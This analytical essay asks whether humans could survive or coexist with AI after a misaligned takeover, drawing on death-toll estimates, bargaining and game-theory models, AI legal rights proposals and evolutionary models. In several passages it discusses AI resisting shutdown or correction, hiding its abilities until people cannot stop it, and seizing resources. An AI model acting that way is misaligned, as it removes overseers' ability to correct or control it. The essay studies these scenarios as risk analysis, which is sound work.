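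In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky replied to the sunlight argument with a comparison to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, who had about $170 billion at the time. The same 4.5 parts in ten billion of his fortune is $77, but Arnault will not send $77 to everyone who would like it. He could afford about 2.2 billion gifts of that size, and there are far more than 2.2 billion things to spend $77 on. Being able to give the money away does not make him want to. Similarly, Yudkowsky argued, the size of the solar system gives an AI no reason to leave a gap in its solar collectors so that sunlight can reach the Earth.

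Even if some AIs used only a few gigawatts and never built the collectors, a single ambitious one would be enough to use up the sunlight, unless the others stopped it. Yudkowsky argues that if a company's AI escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. An unambitious system might also build an ambitious one to do its work.

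Yudkowsky's reply refutes the claim that people would be safe simply because space is large, but Christiano and Greenblatt do not make that claim. Greenblatt agrees that if AI had full power and no motive at all to keep people alive, everyone would die. He and Christiano argue that because keeping people alive would take few resources, a very small motive could be enough. The question is then how likely AI is to have such a motive.

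### Whether AI would care even slightly

Here, an AI "cares" about people if it would give something up to keep them alive, whether or not it feels anything. Christiano argued that AI might care in this sense in a comment on another essay by Soares, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). Humans are the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, and they spend more than a millionth of their resources on protecting weaker creatures. Modern AI learns from human writing, and its trainers reward it for acting kindly. Christiano therefore finds it strange to be confident that AI would be a million times less kind than people.

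Humans are only one species, and their record of kindness to animals is mixed. People pay for nature reserves, but they spend far more on eating animals than on protecting them. A little kindness did not save the animals that people had a stronger reason to use. The way kindness arose in humans may also be unusual. Soares argues in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022) that actually caring about others is useful in human society because people can detect those who only pretend. An AI might face similar checks during training, but not after it had taken over.

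Soares also believes that making AI care about people a tiny bit is almost as hard as aligning it completely. A reader of Greenblatt's notes argued that a takeover would be evidence that AI has no real concern for people, because if developers had managed to give it that concern, there would probably have been no takeover. This reader put the chance that AI would care even a little at 10 to 15 percent at most. The argument is good, but it is weaker against very small amounts of concern, because training might partly succeed and produce AI that cares somewhat about people but much more about something else. Such a system could take control for the sake of its main goal and still prefer not to kill anyone.

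Even an AI that cared about people might care in the wrong way. Soares thinks an AI that cared about "something kinda like humans" might replace people with an improved version, as people who love nature might redesign it to end the suffering of wild animals. Christiano replied that ordinary kindness includes noticing when the creatures you are helping hate the help. During the exchange, Soares moved somewhat towards thinking that AI would change existing people rather than kill them.

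Another objection is that caring slightly about something does not mean spending a slight share of one's resources on it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents does not spend 1 percent of the fruit budget on apples, but buys only peaches if the two cost the same. Saving the Earth might take only a billionth of an AI's resources, but that could be a whole galaxy, and the AI might have better uses for a galaxy. Greenblatt replied that he means a willingness to give up a billionth of one's resources, however much they would buy. For example, most people would not kill everyone on a planet to gain an extra galaxy. AI could still have this kind of concern, but the objection shows that not every slight concern would be enough.

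Greenblatt's hopes rest even more on the possibility that someone else would offer AI something in return for keeping people alive. AI might meet aliens who wanted humanity to survive, or expect to meet them. It might also cooperate with distant civilisations it could never contact, if each side could work out what the other would do. In the later discussion, Greenblatt gave a 35 percent chance that AI would itself care enough to spend a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping people alive. He gave a 75 percent chance that such deals would provide enough incentive, provided that AI takes them seriously and nobody offers more for a different outcome. Another participant replied that the aliens or distant civilisations might prefer people in a zoo or in frozen storage. We have no evidence about what aliens would trade for, so the 75 percent figure deserves much less confidence than the estimates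 based on how training works.

### Estimates of the death toll

Greenblatt estimated that, if misaligned AI took over, about half of the people alive would die on average, with a 25 percent chance that everyone would. He called his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. He gave an 85 percent chance that AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20 percent chance that a small motive would fail to save them, for instance because AI was impatient or racing a rival. This gives about a 70 percent chance (85 percent times 80 percent) that AI would have such a motive and that it would be enough to save people. He then adjusted for AI with a stronger motive and AI with no interest in rapid growth to reach the estimates for industrial expansion in the table.

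| Cause | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| AI that actively wants to kill people or change them drastically | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | No figure, but about 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The extinction figures add up to about 24 percent, which Greenblatt rounds to 25. In the other 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die, which adds 26 percentage points and brings the average death toll to about half of all people. "Death" here includes changing someone into a very different person without their consent, but not copying their mind into a computer with their consent.

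Christiano similarly estimates about a 50 percent chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths. Greenblatt has changed his figures several times. In a comment on Soares's essay, he gave a 50 percent chance that AI would kill more than 99 percent of people and, if it did, a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone. He later lowered the first figure to about 20 percent. After publishing his notes, he became more pessimistic again about industrial expansion, and raised his estimate of the chance that this expansion would kill more than half of humanity, or do something similarly bad to them, to about 35 percent. These changes came from further thought rather than new data, so his estimates are best read as a summary of how he weighs the arguments.

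The risk of extinction still depends heavily on which estimates are used. Multiplying Carlsmith's original 5.4 percent by Greenblatt's 25 percent gives a chance of extinction of about 1.4 percent. MIRI's leaders put it above 90 percent, partly because they think a takeover is much more likely and they expect almost nobody to survive one.

### Living under AI that cares

If people's survival depends on whether AI cares about them, developers could try to make it care. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, proposed this at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He expects any capable AI agent to seek survival and more control, and thinks attempts to keep it submissive will fail because it will be much smarter than people. *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models with 'maternal instincts'* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that Hinton knows of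 only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, which is a baby controlling its mother. He wants AI to have something like a mother's instinct to protect her child.

Hinton does not know how to do this technically, but he called the research critical, according to Egan (2025) in *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive superintelligent AI*. Evolution shaped maternal care over a very long time, and nothing similar has shaped AI. In September 2026, Hinton still said that current AI mainly pursues whatever goal people give it, not their well-being, according to Ma (2026) in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*.

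Even if developers gave AI an instinct to protect people, it might not last. Hinton argued in 2025 that most caring AI systems would not want to remove this instinct, because they would not want people to die. By the same reasoning, a misaligned AI would resist correction, protecting a mistaken idea of care as firmly as a good one. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026) reports that Hinton later questioned whether a protective drive could survive in systems able to rewrite their own code.

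Other critics reject the idea that AI should be like a mother to people. Egan reports that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li called it the wrong way to frame the problem and said nobody should be asked to give up their dignity. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, would rather build cooperative relationships between people and AI. Hinton could answer that dignity and cooperation are of little use to people AI has replaced. But his comparison exaggerates how much control a baby has. A baby can make its mother get up at night, but it can't choose where the family lives or overrule her when she thinks something is bad for it. Babies also grow up to be their mothers' equals, and Hinton does not expect people to become AI's equals.

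In two essays about life after people lose control, the economist Jakub Growiec argues that superintelligence would have no use for people once it had enough robots, so it would keep them only if it valued them for their own sake. It would decide how much each person received and how many people there would be, whether eight billion, a few million or none. Better medicine and greater wealth might make up for some of this, but people's decisions would no longer shape the future.

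In the later essay, from January 2026, Growiec concludes that the only good outcome is superintelligence that pursues humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". Yudkowsky introduced this term in 2004 for what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. Growiec thinks people can never know this volition completely, and that nobody knows how to make AI pursue it.

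Growiec believes that people generally try to control their surroundings, and infers that humanity's deepest wishes include staying in charge of its own future. This creates a tension in his position, because AI that fulfilled those wishes would have to give control back. Growiec admits that he cannot picture a path to a good outcome, and cannot prove his intuition that people would refuse to accept a loss of control. People do willingly let surgeons and pilots take control, but they can usually choose a different one next time.

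Hinton's proposal would remove that choice. TechCentral.ie (2026) quotes him as wanting "AI mothers rather than AI assistants", since people can fire an assistant but not their mother. Hinton sees this as an advantage because it is supposed to keep people safe when they can no longer control AI. But people could not dismiss or overrule such a protector, so, as with Tegmark's benevolent dictator, this is not coexistence.

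A takeover could still end in something close to coexistence. AI might take the rest of the solar system and leave people the Earth, its sunlight and their own governments, stopping them only from building a rival. People would have about as much say as under Tegmark's gatekeeper, but only for as long as the arrangement suited AI's goals. Leaving the Earth intact, however, takes more resources than any other way of keeping people alive. Greenblatt points out that AI with a weaker motive to keep them alive might destroy the biosphere and house people in a shelter, or store their minds on computers using perhaps a trillionth of its resources. These people would count as survivors, but they would depend on AI for air or electricity.

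## Whether people and AI could keep peace by bargaining, trade and law

Before a takeover, people would still run the power stations and chip factories that AI needs, so they could offer to keep them running or threaten to wreck them in a fight. AI could offer people new medicines and inventions. Both sides might do better by making a deal than by fighting, even if neither cares about the other.

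### Why rational parties fight

War destroys things that both sides want, so it is puzzling that rational governments ever fight instead of settling. The political scientist James Fearon tried to explain why in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). His reasoning, now known as the bargaining model of war, also applies to people and AI.

Suppose people and AI are dividing resources worth 1 in total, and the winner of a war would get all of them. AI would win with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever won. On average, AI would get 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war, and people would get 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. AI would therefore prefer any share above 0.5 to war, and people would prefer any share above 0.3, which leaves up to 0.7 for AI. Any split that gives AI between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both sides than war.

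If p is AI's chance of winning, a is what war costs AI and h is what it costs people, both sides prefer peace whenever

p − a < AI's share < p + h

The range is as wide as the two costs added together. Game Theory 101's *The Algebraic Bargaining Model of War* points out that such a range always exists if war is costly, whatever each side's chance of winning. The calculation assumes that the parties can divide the resources in any proportion and that neither enjoys gambling.

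A bargain that is better than war may still be a bad one for people. If AI had a 99 percent chance of winning a war and would lose only 0.1 percent of what was at stake by fighting, it would accept no less than 98.9 percent, so people could get at most 1.1 percent. They might not be able to live decently on that, and peace on such terms would not be coexistence.

Fearon found two main reasons why rational parties might fight anyway. They may have private information about their own strength and a reason to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to make promises that the other side can trust. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that both problems are especially likely between people and AI.

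Bargaining can fail when the two sides disagree about who would win a war. Suppose AI believes it would win with probability 0.8, while people put AI's chance at 0.5. AI will demand at least 0.7, but people will let it have at most 0.6, so they cannot reach a deal. Goldstein expects such disagreements because test scores do not translate into a chance of winning a war, and nobody has fought a war against AI, which would differ from past wars. For example, biological weapons would not harm software. Either side might also bluff.

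Uncertainty alone does not cause war, since two sides that are equally unsure can still agree on the odds. Goldstein therefore adds reasons why the two sides might disagree. AI may analyse evidence differently from people, and people may be overconfident. Someone who thinks AI could never be more than an obedient tool will see no reason to bargain with it.

### When AI keeps getting stronger

AI's promises would be hardest to trust while its power was growing. Suppose its chance of winning a war will rise from 0.6 to 0.9, while the losses from war stay the same. War would then give AI 0.8, so people could expect at most 0.2 from peace, less than the 0.3 they would get by fighting now. AI might promise to leave them 0.3 forever, but nothing would make it keep that promise once it was stronger.

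AI could try to pay people in advance. Suppose each side gets a share of each year's income, and a war would settle the division for good and do lasting damage. At most, AI could give people all of the income in the first year, while it is still weak, and 0.2 of it each year after that. If people fought, they would get 0.3 every year. Fighting would give them more in total if they counted more than seven years after the first. Paying in advance could therefore keep the peace with people who care mainly about the near future, but most people also care about their children's lives.

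Goldstein thinks such a shift in power is likely. Developers can improve AI by adding data and computing power, and new abilities sometimes appear suddenly. AI may also speed up its own improvement. He compares the danger to Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, meant to stop Iraq from becoming stronger. He also cites later work by Fearon suggesting that bargaining can still prevent war if power shifts gradually, so sudden jumps may be the most dangerous.

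Some deals would shift power. If people and AI bargained over whether people keep a working off switch, any agreement would change who would win a later fight. The same is true of a deal that lets AI improve itself a little.

People have an advantage early on because a company today can shut down a suspicious AI system with little loss and without anything like a war. But this also gives a misaligned system a reason to hide its abilities until people can no longer shut it down.

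If a war started, both sides might still want to limit it. Countries at war often hold back because they recognise the same stopping points, such as a coastline or the use of nuclear weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling studied these *focal points*, which let opponents coordinate without talking. Many focal points work because the two sides are alike, as when each spares the other's cities partly to protect its own. Goldstein worries that AI may have no cities or civilians to protect, and that its data centres may be inside human cities.

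Goldstein suggests better tests of AI's abilities, so that both sides agree more closely about who would win a conflict, and a cap on how much AI improves. He also suggests giving AI its own territory, such as Antarctica, and letting AI systems take part in democratic politics, because democracies rarely fight each other. The cap addresses the most serious problem, but competing companies and governments would have to accept it. Letting AI systems vote could defeat the purpose of keeping the peace, because systems that can copy themselves could soon outnumber human voters.

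### Giving AI the right to trade

The law professor Peter Salib and Goldstein work out another remedy in more detail in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They argue that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as companies already can. The proposal is meant to protect people, and does not depend on whether AI is conscious.

Under current law, an AI system is its owner's property. A company whose system only partly shares its aims will want to retrain or replace it, and the courts and police would support the company. A misaligned system that can plan ahead would expect this and have reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the conflict with invented numbers, treating all people as one player and all AI as another. In their example, an attack by people includes shutting AI down or retraining it.

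| | People leave AI alone | People attack AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI leaves people alone | 3,000 each | AI gets 0, people get 5,000 |
| AI attacks people | AI gets 5,000, people get 0 | 1,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Attacking brings 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent, and 1,000 instead of 0 against an attacker. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each by leaving each other alone. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening to punish AI would not help, because it already expects people to shut it down.

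These numbers are based on the assumption that striking first brings a large advantage. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other assumptions would produce a different game, and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. The game is a useful test of a remedy but weak evidence that people and AI would end up at war.

The most obvious remedy is a right not to be deleted or retrained. In Salib and Goldstein's example, this could leave AI with 1,500 if it obeyed people who exploited it, and people with 3,500. Both would prefer this, since AI gets only 1,000 from mutual attack and people get only 3,000 from leaving AI alone. But this solution is fragile. If attacking a peaceful opponent brought 3,999 instead of 5,000, the total would be too small to give AI more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000. AI would also have reason to doubt that people would keep respecting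 a right that costs them money.

Trade is different because both sides gain from it. An AI system might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use for its own goals. Without enforceable contracts, whoever delivered first would risk getting nothing in return. A court can solve this problem by making the other side deliver what it owes. It could enforce many small deals, but not a contract not to go to war, because there might be no courts left after a successful takeover.

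In the example, each deal is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could get by attacking. An attack would end the trade, so both sides have a reason to keep the peace.

Salib and Goldstein do not account for later gains usually counting for less in this calculation. They say that doing so would generally just mean more deals are needed, but that is true only if gains lose value slowly. If each deal is worth 0.06 percent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.0006 = 5,000, the same as an attack. With any faster decline, attacking is worth more however long the trade could have lasted. A risk that the relationship will break down has the same effect. With a deal every day, trade is still worth more as long as the yearly decline is below about 20 percent, but with a deal every month the limit is only about 0.7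 percent. For trade to be worth more than attacking, people and AI would therefore need to trade often or gain a lot from each deal.

Trust would matter even if trade were worth more than an attack. A side that expects the other to attack should attack too, because it would then get 1,000 instead of nothing. If trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side should keep the peace only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. If trade is worth 20,000, a little over 6 percent is enough. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to be very large and think that giving AIs legal rights would signal people's peaceful intentions.

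They also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These results support the general idea, but neither side could copy itself to do the other's work, as an advanced AI might.

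### Whether people would have anything to sell

People who hope to trade with AI often hear the reply that "we don't trade with ants". The implied reason is that ants have nothing people want, and if they did, people could take it. Katja Grace, who co-led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, calls this explanation broadly wrong in *We don't trade with ants* (2023). Ants could do jobs that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of narrow pipes, but nobody can explain the job to an ant or agree a price with it, whereas people and AI can already talk to each other.

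Being able to talk makes a deal possible but not necessarily attractive. A builder who could talk to ants might pay them to leave a building site, or might find it cheaper to pour the concrete anyway. The comparison with ants is therefore a poor argument that trade with AI is impossible, but a reasonable warning that a stronger party may take something a weaker one is using instead of bargaining for it.

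Economists have a more precise reason to expect trade. Someone has a *comparative advantage* in a job if they give up less than others would to do it. In Salib and Goldstein's example, Alice is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, while Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice is faster, but doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost earnings, so she hires Betty and is $200 better off.

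In the same way, an AI system that was better than people at everything might still hire them for its less valuable work. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible. It could maintain its own servers, but it would rather use its computing power for mathematics and pay people to do the maintenance. The more valuable its main work became, the more it would lose by doing other jobs, so greater ability would not necessarily end the trade.

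But the example of Alice and Betty leaves out what it takes to keep Betty alive. Suppose Alice is an AI system that can copy itself, and the land and electricity that support Betty during her hour's work could instead run a copy of Alice, which would earn $1,000 in that hour. Hiring Betty still makes Alice $200 better off than doing the tax return herself. But if Alice could take Betty's land and electricity, she would gain more than by trading, unless taking them cost more than $800.

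Betty could lose out even if Alice never broke the law. Alice will pay at most $500 for the tax return, because doing it herself would cost her that much. If other copies of Alice bid as much as $1,000 for the resources Betty needs, Betty can't afford them on her wages. She could still live on land she owned, but then she would be relying on her property rights rather than her skill with tax returns. Comparative advantage means that people will always have something worth doing for AI, but the pay may not be enough to live on.

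Salib and Goldstein recognise this limit. If energy is what limits AI, they expect it to have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and leave people to starve. They hope AI will instead run short of something people don't need, such as specialised computer chips. If Alice has no spare chips, Betty's electricity can't run another copy, so trading with Betty is worthwhile again.

A shortage of chips could protect people for a while, but AI would have good reason to end it by building more factories, which also need land and energy. Salib and Goldstein suggest that powerful AI might instead solve the energy shortage, for example with nuclear fusion. Either could happen, and whatever remains scarce could be something people need. People might also stay better than AI at some jobs for longer than expected, perhaps because robots' hands are less sensitive or because AI comes to prefer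 human work. Trade might last for these reasons, but people's survival should not depend on them.

### What rights would do to human control

Even if trade were worthwhile, giving AI rights could speed up people's loss of control. An AI system that can own property could save money to buy chips, political influence or weapons. It could keep the peace while it was weak and attack once it no longer needed people. By then, people would have lost the chance to defeat it early.

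Salib and Goldstein agree that this could happen, but think rights would reduce the danger overall. Weak AI systems would remain controllable with or without rights, and extremely powerful ones could ignore people either way. Rights would matter for systems in between. In their model, these systems would attack almost immediately if they had no rights, so at worst rights would delay the war.

This reply depends heavily on the assumption that war is otherwise almost certain. If people could control such systems by other means, or had a good chance of avoiding war without giving them rights, giving them rights would add a new danger. Delay also does not always help. In the bargaining example above, people were worse off waiting for AI to grow stronger than fighting early.

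To make delay safer, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons, and require them to report how they use their computing power. Systems that broke these rules could lose money or be barred from some kinds of trade. Because an early violation might do no immediate harm, the penalty would depend on how much closer the violation brought the system to being uncontrollable.

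It is doubtful that such duties would bind AI. A fine deters only a system that expects to need the money later, and regulators have to detect the violation first. OpenAI took months to discover some of its own agents' misbehaviour in 2026. A court order also has little force against a system that has copied itself to computers in another country. Salib and Goldstein answer that the law does not have to be perfect, because it also coordinates what people do. Judges, police and companies would all know that AI's contracts are legally binding, and AI could plan on that basis. This would help only with systems that still depend on human institutions.

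Copying also makes it hard to say who owns what. If an AI system earns $1 million and then makes a thousand copies of itself, courts or lawmakers have to decide whether the copies share the money, and whether all of them are liable when one breaks a contract. A system facing a fine could move its money to another copy. Salib and Goldstein leave open how to count AI systems, but suggest that copies with the same goals might act as a single party if they can coordinate. They would also deny AI any right to copy itself freely, because AI systems could quickly outnumber people. Courts have some experience with similar problems because companies can own and control other companies, but a company cannot quickly duplicate its entire staff.

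Salib and Goldstein would rather grant these rights too early than too late. They expect that if AI then did something frightening, people would unite and take the rights away. But by then many people might depend on AI for their income and oppose taking the rights away. AI systems would also have less reason to trust an arrangement that people could revoke.

### Whether to treat AI as a party with interests

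Companies are already arguing about a more modest kind of protection for AI. On October 8, 2026, Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models, effective November 12. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026) reports that the ban covers only extreme cases and still allows research, dark fiction and ordinary frustration. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, that is, whether their treatment matters for their own sake.

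Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. He later called protecting their welfare "very dangerous", as TechSpot reported in *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026). He worries that models trained to believe their welfare matters will become very hard to control.

The historian Dagomar Degroot (2026), in *Alignment Cuts Both Ways*, takes nearly the opposite view. He argues that people should also adapt to the needs of intelligent machines, and that the exploitation of increasingly capable AI disturbingly resembles colonialism. Degroot thinks this resemblance should change how people approach alignment even if machines can never truly think as people do. He hopes this would help people share the world with more capable minds.

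Anthropic's ban restricts users, but does not let its models own anything or refuse shutdown. It is closer to the basic protections that Salib and Goldstein think would do little to prevent conflict. They also doubt that concern for AI's welfare could support strong legal rights, because scientists disagree about what consciousness is and people have rarely been moved by kindness to grant rights that required them to give something up.

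Suleyman's objection is plausible if AI learns to defend its interests because people tell it that it has some. Developers could then avoid much of the conflict by training systems without such interests and not suggesting to them that they have any. But AI could resist shutdown to protect its goals even if it didn't believe it could suffer. If training can't remove such goals, denying that AI has interests would not prevent the conflict that Salib and Goldstein describe.

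## Whether mutual dependence would keep AI beneficial to people

Bargaining works only between parties that can make agreements and expect each other to keep them. Dependence might protect people even without an agreement, because AI systems that needed people to keep running would endanger themselves by harming people.

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, Samuel Butler expected machines to look after people because the machines would need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce, much as people need farm animals. He anticipated the objection that people eat sheep, and replied that machines could not eat us. But while people keep many sheep because they depend on them, they also decide where the sheep live, when they breed and when they die. Dependence gives the stronger party a reason to keep a population going, but not to give it a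 good life or any say, so the result might not be coexistence even if Butler was right.

He also recognised that machines might stop needing people for the survival of their kind if they developed "reproductive organs", which he thought a remote prospect. Chip factories and power stations that run without people would be the modern equivalent.

### Why helping has to pay the helper

Ecologists call a relationship between two species a *mutualism* if both gain from it. Bees, for example, get nectar from flowers and carry the flowers' pollen. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) reviews research on mutualisms and notes that they are rarely stable by default. Their stability depends on repeated contact, a choice of partners and some way of punishing exploitation.

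A benefit that everyone shares gives no advantage to the one who provides it. Suppose two families of AI systems both depend on human engineers. One spends 5 percent of its income on keeping people healthy, while the other spends everything on making more copies of itself. Healthy engineers maintain both families equally well, but only the first family pays for their health. Its size relative to its rival shrinks by 5 percent with each generation, and after 50 generations that ratio is about 8 percent of what it was. This would happen even if both families would die out without people, because natural selection acts on current differences in growth, not on future consequences.

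Some species avoid this problem by treating partners according to whether they help. Soybean plants, for example, house bacteria in their roots that supply them with nitrogen. When the bacteria in a root nodule stop supplying nitrogen, the plant sends that nodule less oxygen, so bacteria that help the plant do better than those that don't.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, doubts that mutual dependence would protect people for long. Natural selection needs only that individuals differ, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others. He argues that AI will meet all three conditions, since companies copy and adapt successful systems and abandon the rest. He expects competition to favour selfish AI, meaning AI whose behaviour helps it spread at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. For example, a system told not to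 get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, and may therefore earn more. He accepts that people could return AI's help but, as with trade, only while they had something useful to offer.

### Helping people as insurance against failure

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, describe how selection could favour AI that helps people, even though helping slows its growth. They divide AI into *lineages*, such as one developer's family of models. A lineage consists of many instances, each a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a standard model. A generation is one cycle of training and use, lasting three months to a year.

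In a normal cycle, each instance earns resources for running instances in the next cycle. A self-directed instance puts all of its resources into this growth, while a helpful instance diverts a fraction c to work that is useful to people, such as public health.

Instances of a lineage share software, data centres and power supplies, so one fault can stop them all. This happens with probability p in each cycle. People then restore a helpful instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately people direct their support. At s = 1 they restore only helpful instances, and at s = 0.5 they make no distinction. If s is high, helping people is a slight disadvantage in normal cycles but makes an instance more likely to be restored after a failure.

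Suppose failures happen in 2 percent of cycles, helping uses 5 percent of an instance's resources, s is 0.9, and AI can restore 2 percent of its instances without people. If a self-directed instance normally supports 1.5 instances in the next cycle, three lineages would fare as follows.

| How often the lineage helps | Growth in a normal cycle | Share left after a failure | Long-run growth per cycle |
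|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 50% | 12% | 42.6% |
| 25% of the time | 48% | 32% | 43.7% |
| Always | 42.5% | 92% | 41.3% |

The lineage that never helps grows fastest in normal cycles, but a failure wipes out 88 percent of it, and all later growth starts from what is left. The lineage that always helps loses less in a failure but gives up too much growth in normal cycles. Helping about a quarter of the time gives the fastest growth in the long run.

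The best share is easiest to derive if people restore only helpful instances and AI cannot restore itself. A lineage that helps a share f of the time then keeps a fraction f of its instances after a failure, and multiplies by m(1 − cf) in a normal cycle, where m is 1.5 in the example. Because growth compounds, the long-run rate is the average of the logarithms:

p log f + (1 − p) log[m(1 − cf)]

This is highest when p/f = (1 − p)c/(1 − cf), which simplifies to f = p/c. Selection therefore favours more help when failures are common and less when helping takes more from the helper.

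With imperfect targeting and some ability of AI to restore itself, the favoured share becomes

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)k/r

Here r = 2s − 1 is how much more likely people are to restore a helpful instance than a self-directed one, and k is AI's capacity to restore itself divided by people's capacity to restore it. A negative result counts as 0, and anything above 1 counts as 1. Lo and Zhao call the three terms the *hedge*, which is the value of helping as insurance, *leakage*, which is the human support that reaches self-directed systems by mistake, and *substitution*, which is AI's own ability to recover. Leakage and substitution both make helping less worthwhile as insurance.

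In the example, the hedge is 0.02/0.05 = 0.4 and leakage is 0.98 × 0.1/0.8 = 0.1225. The favoured share then depends on k:

- At k = 0.02, it is 0.4 − 0.1225 − 0.0245 = 0.253.
- At k = 0.2, it is 0.4 − 0.1225 − 0.245 = 0.0325.

AI can therefore lose nearly all its incentive to help while people are still five times better than AI at restoring it.

### How much help people would need

Selection may favour some help but not enough for people to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful activity makes the human population grow faster and self-directed activity makes it grow more slowly, and that both effects become stronger as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If these effects can increase without limit, the share of help that people need is

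harm ÷ (benefit + harm)

where the two quantities are the effects of equal amounts of self-directed and helpful activity. A required share of 0.2 means that helpful activity does four times as much good as the same amount of self-directed activity does harm. At k = 0.02, AI's net effect on people is then 0.253 × 4 − 0.747 = 0.265, and the population keeps growing. At k = 0.2, it is 0.0325 × 4 − 0.9675 = −0.84, and the population eventually shrinks towards zero.

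These outcomes also require AI to be able to outgrow people without their help. The condition is Mγ_A > γ_H, where M is the number of AI cycles in a human generation, γ_H is the growth rate of the human population without AI, and

γ_A = p log h_A + (1 − p) log m

is the growth rate of a self-directed lineage that nobody restores. The number h_A is how many instances each instance leaves after a failure without human help. If restoration by people brings back one instance for each one lost, h_A equals k, and γ_A is about 0.32 at k = 0.02 and 0.37 at k = 0.2. Even with only 25 cycles in a human generation, the low end of the range that Lo and Zhao use, this gives 8.0 and 9.1. A human population that doubled every generation would have a growth rate of only 0.69, so the condition holds easily. With k = 0.02 and the same human growth, it would fail only if m were below about 1.11.

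The dividing line between growth and decline, which Lo and Zhao call the coexistence threshold, is stricter than the threshold for getting any help. In the example, selection favours some help as long as k is below about 0.23, but people need k to stay below 0.063. At k = 0.02, people get some help if s is above 0.79, but enough only if s is above 0.87.

People could make helping much more attractive by rewarding it in normal cycles too. If the reward multiplied by r makes up for what an instance loses by helping, selection favours constant help. In the example, a somewhat smaller reward is enough because the insurance also has value. An extra 5 percent of an instance's normal resources would make constant help the best strategy at both values of k. The bleak result at k = 0.2 therefore applies when people give AI nothing extra for helping until it breaks down. But the reward is a percentage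 of what AI earns, so people might not be able to provide it if the AI economy became much larger than their own.

### How the incentive could disappear

Growth in the number of AI instances could weaken the incentive by itself. Suppose a fixed number of human engineers restore systems after a failure. If the number of instances grows tenfold, each gets a tenth as much human support, and k rises from 0.02 to 0.2 even if AI gets no better at recovering on its own. The favoured share falls below the required 0.2 much earlier, once there are 3.2 times as many instances as at the start. At the growth rates in the table, this takes about three cycles without a failure. A failure reduces the number of instances and can restore the incentive for a time, but if AI can keep growing without people, there will eventually be too many instances for a failure to have this effect.

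This dilution happens only if helping one system leaves less support for others. A software patch can repair a million copies as easily as one, and Lo and Zhao assume this kind of repair in another version of the model. Dilution is more plausible for chips, electricity and engineers' time.

A lineage could also spend resources on becoming able to restore itself. In the model, once this protects it better than spending the same amount on people, the lineage switches to it and abruptly stops helping them altogether. More reliable AI would have a similar effect. If failures happened in only 0.5 percent of cycles, the hedge would be 0.1, which is less than leakage, and selection would favour no help even at k = 0. Developers have good reason to make failures rarer, so ordinary engineering progress could remove the incentive to help.

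People might also stop directing their support towards helpful AI. Checking how systems behave takes effort, and people who don't check still benefit from better AI. Suppose that, in the example, some people check with an accuracy of 0.9 and the rest restore systems at random. At k = 0.02, about 72 percent of people have to check before selection favours any help, and about 92 percent before it favours enough help. Lo and Zhao find that people who check die out if they get no extra benefit from it. If they do get one, checking can spread, but only once enough people already do it.

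In the model, checking is an inherited trait that changes over human generations, which is odd, but the underlying problem does not depend on inheritance. A customer may prefer the cheapest AI and leave others to support the safest. Governments already deal with similar problems through taxes and compulsory standards, neither of which is in the model.

The most reassuring result applies to AI that cannot restore itself at all. If such AI drives down the human population, it also loses the people who repair it. Each failure then destroys more of the AI population, which does less harm as it shrinks, and people can recover. Lo and Zhao prove that under these conditions the human population cannot dwindle to zero, though it could still fall very far or rise and fall repeatedly. Their model does not include a minimum population needed for recovery. In practice, a population of a few thousand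 might die out through bad luck or lose the skills to recover.

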